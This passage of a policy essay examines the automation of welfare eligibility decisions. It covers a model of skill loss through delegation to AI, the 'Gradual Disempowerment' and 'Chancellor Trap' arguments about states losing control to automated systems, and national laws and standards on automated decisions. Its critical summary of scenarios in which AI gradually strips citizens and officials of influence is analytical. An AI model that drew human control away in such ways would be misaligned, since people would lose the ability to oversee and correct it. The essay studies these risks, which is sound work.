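This curve contains a saddle point, where neither skill nor delegation changes, but the slightest push to either side of the curve grows. In the default case (a = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), the saddle is at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3. There the learner is as good as the AI, so she has no reason to delegate more or less. Her skill stays constant because she learns at a rate of 2/3 × 1/2 and forgets at the same rate, 2 × 1/3 × 1/2.

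Now suppose she starts with skill 0.4 and delegates 30 per cent of her tasks. Her skill rises at a rate of 0.24 × (0.42 − 0.24), or 0.043. Delegation also rises, at a rate of 0.63 × (0.36 − 0.25), or 0.069, because the AI is still better than she is. Solving the equations numerically shows how both change from there, in arbitrary units of time.

| Time | Skill | Share delegated | Share below which skill would still recover | Average loss with the AI | Average loss had she never used it |
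|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Her skill peaks at about 0.43, when she delegates 40 per cent of her tasks. From then on she forgets faster than she learns. By the time she delegates 52 per cent, her skill is back at 0.4, and it keeps falling towards zero. Because she never catches up with the AI, she sees no reason to delegate less.

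The AI helps the learner at first, but after about a quarter of a time unit she would have been doing better without it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that such a reversal always happens to a learner who starts out worse than the AI. It would be hard to notice from the quality of her work, because the average loss stays below its starting value and eventually settles at 0.25, the same as the AI's. To see what she had lost, one would have to compare her with someone who had kept practising.

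Going back also becomes harder the longer she waits. At the start, she could save her skill by cutting delegation from 30 per cent to just under 24 per cent. At time 6, she would have to cut it from 78 per cent to under 14 per cent. Once her skill had fallen to 0.1, she would have to cut it to under about 2 per cent.

Her skill collapses only if she delegates more as she falls further behind. If the share she delegates is fixed, her skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With half the tasks delegated, this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If the learner in the table had kept delegating 30 per cent of her tasks, her skill would have risen to 0.54, above the AI's. Delegating a fixed share still leaves her less skilled than delegating nothing.

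### Better AI and possible remedies

The AI's skill affects the learner only by making delegation more attractive, since it does not appear in the equation for θ. A better AI makes delegation attractive at more levels of human skill. Take someone with skill 0.7 who delegates 20 per cent of her tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.5, she outperforms it, delegates less and ends with full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 1/9. Because the boundary slopes upwards, the limit on delegation at skill 0.7 is at most 1/9, or about 11 per cent. She delegates more than that, so she no longer ends with full skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a good enough AI has this effect on anyone who starts with less than full skill and delegates any tasks.

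The paper examines three remedies. The learner could cut delegation more sharply whenever she outperforms the AI. This works for some learners, but not for the one in the table, who never outperforms it. The learner could also apply her own penalty to each delegated task. For the learner in the table, a penalty of 0.11 is enough, because it cancels the AI's initial advantage. Or a teacher could penalise AI-generated work. If this raises the loss on detected work from 0.25 to 0.5, a detection probability of 44 per cent has the same effect.

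Studying the AI's answers helps only modestly. If learning from them is half as strong as forgetting, a learner who delegates everything ends up with a skill of 1/6 instead of zero. The two end states also appear in simulations with noisy feedback, several skills and an AI whose quality depends on its user, but Huang and Vishnoi have proofs only for the basic version.

The model describes individual learners, and nobody has calibrated it. Huang and Vishnoi offer it as a guide to qualitative patterns, and they invented the paper's only dataset to show how a researcher could estimate the parameters. The figures in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how fast real people lose skill or to judge whether real AI systems are past the danger point.

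### From one learner to an agency

In an agency, skill consists of the number of caseworkers, their training and the procedures for handling difficult cases. For the model to describe an agency, these would have to shrink as the system takes over and grow when officials decide more claims. The shrinking is plausible, since an agency can dismiss half its caseworkers in a month, much faster than anyone forgets how to do a job. The growth is less plausible, because deciding more claims gives officials practice, but someone still has to pay for new posts.

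Delegation would also have to follow measured performance. Agencies often hand over decisions to save money or because a new law permits it, and they may do so in one step, as the Netherlands did with speeding fines. That step can take an agency across the boundary even when its officials make better decisions than the system.

An agency that tracks performance needs to compare officials and the system on the same kind of claim. Otherwise, officials who get only the claims the software cannot process will seem to be getting worse, and managers will delegate more to the software. Huang and Vishnoi note a similar problem with learners who choose which tasks to do themselves, and recommend measuring skill on randomly chosen tasks done without AI. A benefits agency could do this by giving officials a random share of ordinary claims.

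Agencies can preserve skills more easily than individual learners because they can concentrate practice in a few staff. A learner who delegates 95 per cent of her tasks gets very little practice, but an agency that delegates 95 per cent of 10,000 monthly claims still has 500 left. At fifteen minutes each, these give one caseworker nearly full-time work, so she can stay as skilled as before. The agency has lost capacity, but it still has someone who can train new staff.

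### When the state needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much larger claim about reversibility. They argue that the step-by-step replacement of people by AI could permanently deprive citizens of influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden advance in AI or any system that seeks power. For the state, the argument runs as follows:

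1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI could take over much of this work, and governments have strong incentives to let it.
3. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to serve them, and their votes and protests lose force too.
4. The economy and culture cannot be relied on to correct the state, because the same pressures weaken people's influence there.
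5. Citizens may therefore lose their influence, and with it the means of getting it back.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise with historical evidence. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for resources. They also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to heed their citizens. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Institutions may survive an influx of oil money if they were already strong when it arrived.

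Automating benefit decisions removes officials but leaves the tax base alone. Kulveit and colleagues regard officials as a check on the state because they interpret the law and can question or refuse an order. A government may want software for this reason, since software doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction. Kulveit and colleagues have reason to worry about cases like Australia's Robodebt scheme, which stopped checking manually before raising debts. However, officials can use their discretion without giving citizens any more influence, as the Dutch officer did in giving a girl a smaller grant because she could sew.

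The incentive to save money in the second premise clearly applies to welfare benefits, but the incentive to compete with other states mostly doesn't. A country that keeps human soldiers might lose a war to one that replaces them, but keeping human caseworkers doesn't create that risk.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections could continue while ministers rely on AI for advice and drafting, and administration becomes too complex for citizens to criticise. They cite no state in which this has happened, and they acknowledge that the importance of human participation is hard to recognise because we have never seen its absence. That is a fair point, but it also means that nobody has been able to test the premise directly.

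The fourth premise includes the argument that if AI takes people's jobs and the state pays them benefits out of taxes on AI profits, they become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A policy meant to protect them would then weaken their bargaining position and make eligibility decisions matter far more than they do now.

The conclusion, which Kulveit and colleagues extend to possible human extinction, requires all of these steps to happen across most of the world, and they give no probabilities. Automated eligibility decisions provide some evidence that governments will replace officials, but very little about whether democracies would then lose the ability to change course.

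### Control upstream of the signature

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that officials can lose real authority even if they all keep their posts. An official with too many files to read depends on whatever selects the documents, drafts the decision and defines good performance. Checking a draft properly means going back to the original records, while approving it takes a click, so she approves it. Through many small procedural changes, control moves to the steps before the formal sign-off without anyone deciding to transfer it.

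A caseworker who is neither lazy nor gullible can still have good reasons to approve a system's recommendation. Suppose the system recommends awarding Anna Berg 120 euros. To override it, the caseworker must telephone Anna, find out how long Anna's brother will stay and write down her reasons. She would also be blamed for ignoring the system if her override turned out to be wrong, whereas she could point to the system if she had followed a wrong recommendation.

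Niu draws this mechanism from the history of imperial China. In the late Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep power for himself. The court then had so much paperwork that it had to employ secretaries, who attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved the draft. These cases show that a ruler can lose control without losing any formal power. They can't show how often this happens, because Niu chose them to illustrate the mechanism, and an emperor had no courts or voters to tell him what his secretaries had left out.

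Niu also predicts that failures will reach the public less often, because a smoothly running administration absorbs them internally. Niu tested this on a small sample of ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. In years after a country had put more of its public services online, it was less likely to appear in a database of AI incidents compiled from media and other public reports. A rise of 0.1 on the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in that probability. The estimate is imprecise (−1.004, standard error 0.498). A second specification gives a clearer result but can use only six of the countries. Niu found no clear link between online services and the rate of the incidents that did become public.

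This support is weak because the index measures online services rather than AI, and the incidents include failures unrelated to government. Niu also concedes that the data cannot rule out the alternative explanation that capable administrations simply have fewer failures.

### Repeal, rehire and re-procure

Despite all of these arguments, handover is not irreversible in general. A legislature can repeal the law that lets a computer decide, provide money to rehire caseworkers and order the agency to buy different software. Governments do sometimes turn back, as Indiana did when it cancelled the automation of its welfare system. It remains unclear how much of a handover each of these measures can undo.

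Repeal restores formal authority, and can do so quickly, but it only works on rules that have been enacted. The thirty-day rule that counts Anna's brother as part of her household exists only in code. Parliament could overturn it by defining "household", but it would first have to learn that the rule exists. Niu's argument is strongest here, because the agency's own reports may show no sign of a problem.

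But claimants are outside the agency and can see mistakes that its managers can't. Anna knows that her brother is sleeping on the sofa. She can object, go to court or write to her member of parliament, and no drafting tool in the agency controls what she writes. This protection is weaker for people the system overpays, who may not notice until the agency demands the money back, and for people who were entitled to more but never learned how the agency calculated the amount.

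An agency differs most from Huang and Vishnoi's learner in being able to rehire. In their equations, skill grows only through practice, and a learner whose skill is exactly zero can never regain any. An agency can hire people who learned the work elsewhere, perhaps from a neighbouring municipality or out of retirement. This gets harder as more agencies automate, and if they all do so within a few years, few trained caseworkers will be left to hire. Kulveit and colleagues expect such shortages to begin even earlier, because people stop training for work that they think AI will soon do. An agency might therefore be able to return to human caseworkers if it acted alone, but if all agencies tried at once, it could take many years or prove impossible.

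An agency that buys new software from another vendor still leaves its decisions to an automated system. It also needs staff who know the rules well enough to tell the new vendor what the system should do. This would have been a serious obstacle for the two Dutch systems in which IT experts could hardly isolate the decision rules.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from automation will use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which brings more automation and more money. A vendor with a large benefits contract has a reason to lobby for it, but so do firms that build motorways and warships, and legislatures still cancel some of their contracts. The argument therefore works only if AI vendors become much harder to overrule than other contractors. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why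 this might happen, but no evidence that it has. They also regard laws that require human oversight as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round them grows as automation becomes more valuable.

On this evidence, an agency that automates while other agencies keep their caseworkers can go back, but at great expense. It can reduce that expense in advance by leaving some ordinary claims with officials. At the original cost of 500 euros per mistake, an official's decision costs 29 euros more than the system's, so reserving 500 claims a month costs 174,000 euros a year. That is less than a twentieth of the assumed 4 million euros for going back. It would not pay for a full staff, but the agency would keep at least one person who could train the others, and it could compare its officials with the system every month on the same kind of claim.

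## Laws that let computers decide

A statute that creates a benefit usually names someone who may grant it, such as a minister or the head of an agency, and officials act in that person's name. A computer program holds no office, so a letter it sends may have no legal force unless a statute covers the situation, as an Australian taxpayer found in 2018.

A taxpayer named Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office both tax and interest. In December 2014 he received a letter saying the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, and he paid it. An official had generated the letter by typing figures into a program that fills in templates, but had never seen the result. The tax office later demanded the rest of the interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, two of three Federal Court judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive it. In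 their view, a decision requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and no official had concluded that the interest should be waived. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt because agencies increasingly decide cases without anyone thinking about them.

The majority's view is easy to defend as a way of dealing with one official's mistake. But under it, if nobody at the agency forms a conclusion about Anna Berg, the invented rent-supplement claimant, the letter awarding her 120 euros might not be a decision, and she might have nothing to appeal against. Legislatures have closed this gap in four ways. They treat the computer's output as an official's decision, allow automation only where an official would have no discretion, give people rights against automated decisions, or grant an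 agency a general power to automate, with safeguards.

### The computer as the Secretary

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department, called the Secretary, arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary could make under social security law. The program's decision then counts as the Secretary's. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 does the same for the immigration minister. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's benefit decisions, provided an officer is responsible for operating it.

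Under such a clause, Anna's letter would legally be the Secretary's decision, even though the Secretary has never heard of her. She could appeal in the usual way, and the agency could not disown the letter because nobody had thought about it. Lawyers are used to this kind of fiction because ministers have long answered for decisions that officials make in their names, but in those cases an official has at least seen the file.

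The same legal device can produce a decision without a computer. In August 2026 the Australian Senate amended a bill on disability insurance so that a request for reassessment counts as refused if the agency has not answered within 90 days. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that this gives the person something to challenge. A review can start only after a refusal, and in these cases nobody has made one.

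The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, treats express authority from Parliament as necessary whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. It also requires the bill to identify, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility, usually the minister or the head of the agency.

Section 6A does not limit the kinds of decision the department can automate, so its wording would allow a program to judge hardship, for example. A general principle of administrative law may still prevent this. An official with discretion must consider each case on its merits and may not bind herself in advance to a fixed rule, which is what using a program with fixed criteria does. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns agencies that Senate committees will look for this problem in any bill on automated decisions.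 Section 6A settles only whose decision it is, so a court can still find that the Secretary got the law wrong, as happened with the Robodebt scheme.

### Where nothing is left to judge

Germany limits automated decisions in a way that Australia's older clauses do not. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a formal decision entirely by automatic means, but only if another legal provision permits it. Section 35a therefore does not authorise any such decision by itself. The authority must also have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment where the courts largely accept its officials' own judgement, as they do with many examination grades.

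Section 35a probably wouldn't keep the question of Anna's brother with an official, even though "household" is vague. German lawyers treat most vague terms as having one correct reading, which the courts ultimately decide, so an official who applies them has no margin of assessment. A legislature could therefore let a computer apply the thirty-day rule to Anna and leave a court to decide whether the rule was a correct reading of the statute. Section 35a keeps genuine choices with officials but gives much less protection against bad definitions.

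The agencies with the most decisions to make also have separate rules. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, tax offices may assess tax by computer alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text field on the return, which then goes to an official. The code also requires tax offices that use risk-management software to randomly select a sufficient number of returns for officials to examine fully. This resembles the random audit that the formal models require, though the code doesn't set the sample size.

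For social benefits, Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code again sets only the condition that there is no reason for an official to step in, and omits the one about discretion. In return, it obliges the authority to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would have missed. If Anna wrote that her brother was staying only until he found a flat, the authority would have to consider it, but she would have to know that it mattered. So in Germany the strictest wording covers general administration, while the rules for tax and benefits, where automation saves the most work, are looser and rely more on what people write on their forms.

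Finland, by contrast, passed its law after its tax authority had already automated assessments without a statute that properly covered the practice. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, found that the authority lacked an adequate legal basis. The Finnish constitution requires an Act of Parliament for any exercise of public power and makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, but it was unclear who was answerable for an automated assessment.

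Parliament passed the missing law in 2023. An authority may now decide a case automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in such cases needs individual consideration. It may also do so if an official has already assessed the parts that need it. In Anna's case, a caseworker could decide whether the brother belongs to the household and leave the calculation and the letter to the computer. The computer must follow processing rules that people have written, so it cannot decide by a risk score learned from past cases. Anyone who does not get everything they asked for must be able to request a free review by a person.

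Finland's test is more practical than Germany's because it depends on whether a case needs individual thought rather than on legal categories. Its weakness is that the authority makes that judgement itself, in advance, and saves money if it decides that no individual thought is needed.

### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of benefits clearly qualifies. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

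For governments, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. Article 22 allows a parliament to automate the whole benefits system if the authorising law protects the claimant's rights and interests, but an agency cannot do so on its own initiative.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency could have someone press a button to approve each output. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities try to prevent this by requiring review by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline because it considered the details a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied the score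 and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

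SCHUFA matters for welfare because the court considered how strongly a decision relied on a score, as well as who had formal authority to make it. Suppose a tax office sends fraud scores to a municipality, where officials stop the benefit in 95 of every 100 high-scoring cases. The tax office's score would probably count as a decision, even though the municipality has formal authority. If the officials only opened an investigation, the argument would be weaker, since an investigation may not affect the person significantly enough. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and the judgment concerned two separate organisations. If one agency both calculates the score and decides, the issue is whether its officials' involvement is real. In either case, a lawyer cannot tell from the statutes alone whether Article 22 applies, and also needs to know how often officials depart from the score.

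Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make significant decisions by computer alone without first finding an exception, as long as it gives people information about the decision and lets them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition, with its exceptions, still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Decisions on disability benefits will usually use such data, but many decisions on rent supplements will not.

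The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The change is probably smaller for British benefits offices than for private companies, because the 1998 Act already allowed a computer to decide. But the government can now adjust the definition that determines when the safeguards apply.

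### New Zealand's route to a general power

New Zealand went from automating decisions about a single type of payment to a general power to automate decisions in three years. From 1 July 2023, sections 363A to 363D of the Social Security Act 2018 let the Ministry of Social Development use automated systems when it treated certain child support payments as income. The ministry had to have a standard for automated decisions in force, and the first official version appears in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023). In 2024 the government introduced a bill to extend the power. A summary published by the Parliamentary Counsel Office lists two additions: reapplications for unemployment benefit every 26 weeks and a "traffic light system" for benefit obligations.

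The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025), a confidential briefing that it later released, counts 33 automated processes. Yet in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*, the ministry concedes that clear legislative authority covered only the child support payments, and that some of the automated processes contained discretionary decisions. The ministry blacked out its legal advice, so outsiders cannot tell how serious it thought the problem was.

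The ministry considered removing automation from everything the law did not clearly cover, and its reasons for not doing so are the best real example so far of a reversal cost. It estimated that granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. With over 900,000 recipients, that is roughly 37 grants per staff member per working day. Before automating the treatment of child support payments, it had also estimated that doing so would save it from hiring about 150 people. These are the ministry's own figures in support of its preferred option. The energy payment also requires little judgement, so the estimate is little guide to the cost of returning only the discretionary decisions to officials. Still, the order of events fits the argument about path dependence. The ministry automated first, then told ministers that going back would be too expensive,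 and Parliament changed the law to fit what the ministry was already doing.

It did so in the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026, which passed its third reading on 29 May, as the minister announced in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). The government passed the Act under urgency, which let it skip the select committee and public submissions. The Act received royal assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), and the ministry could use the new power from 1 July.

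New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* widened the ministry's power to automate decisions with a small change in wording. Section 363A already let the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation", but only on matters in a short list. The bill repealed the list and extended the power to social assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation.

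In its *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), the Ministry of Social Development answered no to a standard question about whether the bill created or amended a power to determine people's rights with significant effects on them. This is right in a narrow sense, since the ministry could already suspend benefits, but the bill changed whether an official had to be involved.

### A standard that the ministry writes

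The main safeguard is the ministry's Automated Decision-Making Standard, which it updated on 7 May 2026, three weeks before the bill passed. The text, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), has some strong provisions. The ministry must tell people the outcome, how to challenge it and who is accountable. A person must carry out any review and may look beyond the part of the decision that the computer made. The ministry must also monitor each system and check at least every three years that it still complies.

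Other provisions give the ministry a lot of latitude. Staff must assess a system's accuracy before it starts, but the standard sets no minimum. Each system has a "Business Owner", who is accountable for the process and can accept any remaining risk of bias, as well as the legal risk of automating a discretionary decision. The chief executive may approve exceptions to the whole standard. In effect, a manager accepts risks on behalf of claimants, who would bear most of the loss.

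CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that the ministry can rewrite the standard whenever it likes, without Parliament. This is slightly overstated, because the bill requires the ministry to consult the Privacy Commissioner, the Human Rights Commission and anyone else it considers appropriate, and the standard must address seven topics, including bias, transparency and human oversight. But the ministry does not need the consent of those it consults. The seven topics also match the headings the ministry had already used in its standard of 7 May, in the same order, and Parliament left the ministry to decide what the standard says about each.

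The ministry has promised to use automation more narrowly than the bill allows. In *Modernising our processes*, on its Work and Income website, it says it will automate only rules-based decisions "where no discretion is required" and will not use generative AI. The bill contains neither limit, and the standard defines automation broadly enough to include machine learning. A later government could drop both promises without changing the Act. Some of the government's own advisers seem to have shared this concern. The ministry's disclosure statement records that the Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the wider safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. It also records that a committee on legislative design warned of the risks of such a broad provision. The ministry made changes in response but kept the broad power.

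CCS also argues that a system designed to save money will tend towards refusal. The ministry expects a package that includes the new Act and an earlier one on benefit reviews to save a net NZ$158 million over five years, but it attributes only about NZ$20.5 million to the new Act. All of that comes from a change that removes 18-year-olds from their caregivers' benefits unless the caregiver confirms that they are still dependent and in education. If a caregiver doesn't answer, the system removes the 18-year-old, and the state saves money even if the 18-year-old still qualified.

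In Parliament, supporters promised fewer delays and mistakes and more time for staff to help people into jobs. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* also reports a complaint from Helen White of the opposition Labour Party. She said the description of the problem the bill was meant to solve had been blacked out in the impact statement, which made it very hard to know what was going on. She had a point, because a legislature asked to authorise an existing practice needs to know what is wrong with it.

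The EU's AI Act classes AI used for welfare eligibility as high-risk, but does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people have written. CCS describes New Zealand's system as that kind of software, which weakens the contrast it draws between New Zealand and the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to New Zealand's system, because that article covers any automated processing, however simple.

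### Computers that form a state of mind

Australia has gone further in one respect, by legislating openly to automate judgement. The National Disability Insurance Scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Most of this legislation aims to slow spending growth, but one schedule permits automated decisions.

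iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The majority in Pintarich found no decision because no official had formed a conclusion, but the last item would in effect let the law treat a computer as having formed one.

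The scheme depends on such judgements. The agency has to determine which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each participant, considering value for money, the help that family members give and, under another of the Senate's amendments, the risk that refusing a support would harm family relationships. The power to automate evaluative determinations does not mean that the agency will automate this one. But the Australian definition explicitly includes real choices between outcomes, which a German authority could not automate under section 35a.

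Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said on LinkedIn that the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions, and that automated decisions would be harder to challenge. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026, as the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* confirms. The health department's summary of the Senate's final amendments lists a new duty to explain debts and give participants 28 days to respond before the agency decides whether to recover the money, but nothing about automated decisions. Greens and independent members still considered the automation powers too broad, abilityNEWS reported. The bill was awaiting royal assent on 21 August, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Australia passes major NDIS overhaul* (2026). The schedule on automation takes effect seven days after assent.

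The general rules that might restrain these powers are less advanced. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt called for a consistent legal framework (Attorney-General's Department, *Use of automated decision-making by government*). The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 and published the results in August 2025 in *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In May 2026 it described the framework as still under consideration (Attorney-General's Department 2026), and in July the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead its development. Three years after the royal commission, Parliament approved wide automation in the disability scheme while safeguards for government as a whole were still being planned. Senators have meanwhile tried to fix individual systems, for example with a bill to let human assessors override an aged-care classification tool.

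### When a legislature should delegate

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for principles that could guide choices about delegation. The paper is about letting AI systems help regulate AI, but a benefits agency faces a problem with the same structure when it automates decisions. Congress delegates to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from the purpose it gave them.

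Caputo draws five lessons:

- Legislatures and courts can adjust the balance between an agent's freedom and their own control, as the US Supreme Court did in 2024 when it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes.
- They should delegate for specific, limited purposes. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit about questions of major importance, and some matters may be unsuitable for delegation altogether.
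- Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency chose the right safety limit can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
- The people affected should have a say, both because they know things that the agency doesn't and because it makes the result more legitimate.
- It is sometimes right to rely on an agent who is more competent.

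Judged by these lessons, the New Zealand power does badly on limiting its purpose, since it covers almost any benefit decision, and on participation, since nobody outside Parliament could make submissions. It does better on giving reasons. In a rule-based system, the rule is the true reason for the decision. If Anna asks why she got 120 euros, the agency can answer that it counts anyone registered at her address for more than thirty days, and she can dispute that. A caseworker might have given a polite reason but acted on a different one. With a risk score, the true reason is a weighted sum of many features, which gives Anna much less to dispute. Caputo hopes that research into how AI systems work will eventually let us learn more about their reasons than we can about an official's.

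But American law is a weaker guide than the list suggests. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking an intelligible principle since the 1930s, so Congress can satisfy the test with very general words. New Zealand's Parliament faces no such constitutional test. Agencies also differ from automated systems because they consist of people, whom a committee can summon and a minister can dismiss. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law will often fit AI badly. The lesson about reasons seems to carry over best, because a court or a claimant can apply it to a single decision without understanding the whole system.

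### Powers on paper

These laws don't show how much an agency has automated. An agency may leave a power unused for years, and New Zealand's 33 processes and Finland's tax assessments show that agencies can also automate well before the law provides for it. Someone who read only the Social Security Act in 2024 would have concluded that the ministry automated a handful of tasks.

Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, iTnews reports, and nine more mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any. None published a policy on how they used the technology. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that their programs make (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC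 seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*).

New Zealand publishes details of some individual uses of automated systems. Another *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) in the Gazette, dated 1 July, covers yearly reviews of two benefits for people who care for orphans and other children whose parents cannot support them. The system continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the carer does not reply by the deadline. The notice cites section 363A(3) as its legal basis, the list that the bill was to repeal that day. It does not state how many carers are affected, how many the ministry expects to miss the deadline, or how often staff restore suspended payments.

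## How agencies decide that a system may do more

When the law allows an agency to automate decisions, the agency still has to judge when a system is good enough to use and when it is good enough to do more. If the agency bases that judgment on performance, someone has to measure it, the agency has to know in advance which result would stop the expansion, and someone must be able to withdraw the system if that result occurs. Canada and the United States have written general rules for making this judgment, but neither government has said how accurate a system must be.

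### Canada's impact score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal departments. Before a department uses a system, it must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Systems at levels I and II may make decisions without human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. A level III system also needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. From level II upwards, the department must also consult at least one expert reviewer, according to a guide to peer review from the Government of Canada (2025).

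A system's level depends on its score in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A benefits system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, would be at level III, where a person must decide every case. But if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions (62 or more), it may deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. That would lower the score to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and move the system to level II, where it can decide alone.

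Better consultation and privacy protection can therefore remove the official from the decision, even if the system makes as many mistakes as before. The instructions also require a department to select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question, which is harder to defend. As a result, a department that never looked for a problem can score lower on the risk questions than one that looked and found it.

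The directive requires departments to test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards and publish information on how effective the system is. But like New Zealand's standard, it sets no minimum accuracy. It also doesn't specify any result that would automatically end a system's use.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must make a new assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, applies it to different clients or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance doesn't require a new assessment, and neither does retraining that leaves the system working much the same way. The directive also applies to a pilot if its results affect real clients, so a department can't avoid the rules by calling a system experimental.

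The directive also covers rule-based systems if they replace or assist judgement. It would not cover a program that only calculates 30 per cent of Anna Berg's income, because the statute sets that formula. The thirty-day rule that adds her brother to her household would probably be covered, because a designer used judgement to write that rule. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt from the directive because of its founding statute.

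In June 2025 the Canadian government amended the directive to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to The Button Newsletter.

### The American minimum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the equivalent rules for US federal agencies. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued it as memorandum M-25-21. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people. AI used to decide on federal benefits, detect benefit fraud or allocate care under public insurance is presumed to be high-impact, whether or not an official oversees it, but an agency can rebut this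 presumption in writing.

For high-impact AI, an agency must

- test the system before using it, under conditions that reflect the expected real-world results,
- write an impact assessment that compares the system with the agency's existing process,
- monitor it for falling performance and harmful effects,
- train the people who operate it,
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable,
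- give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate,
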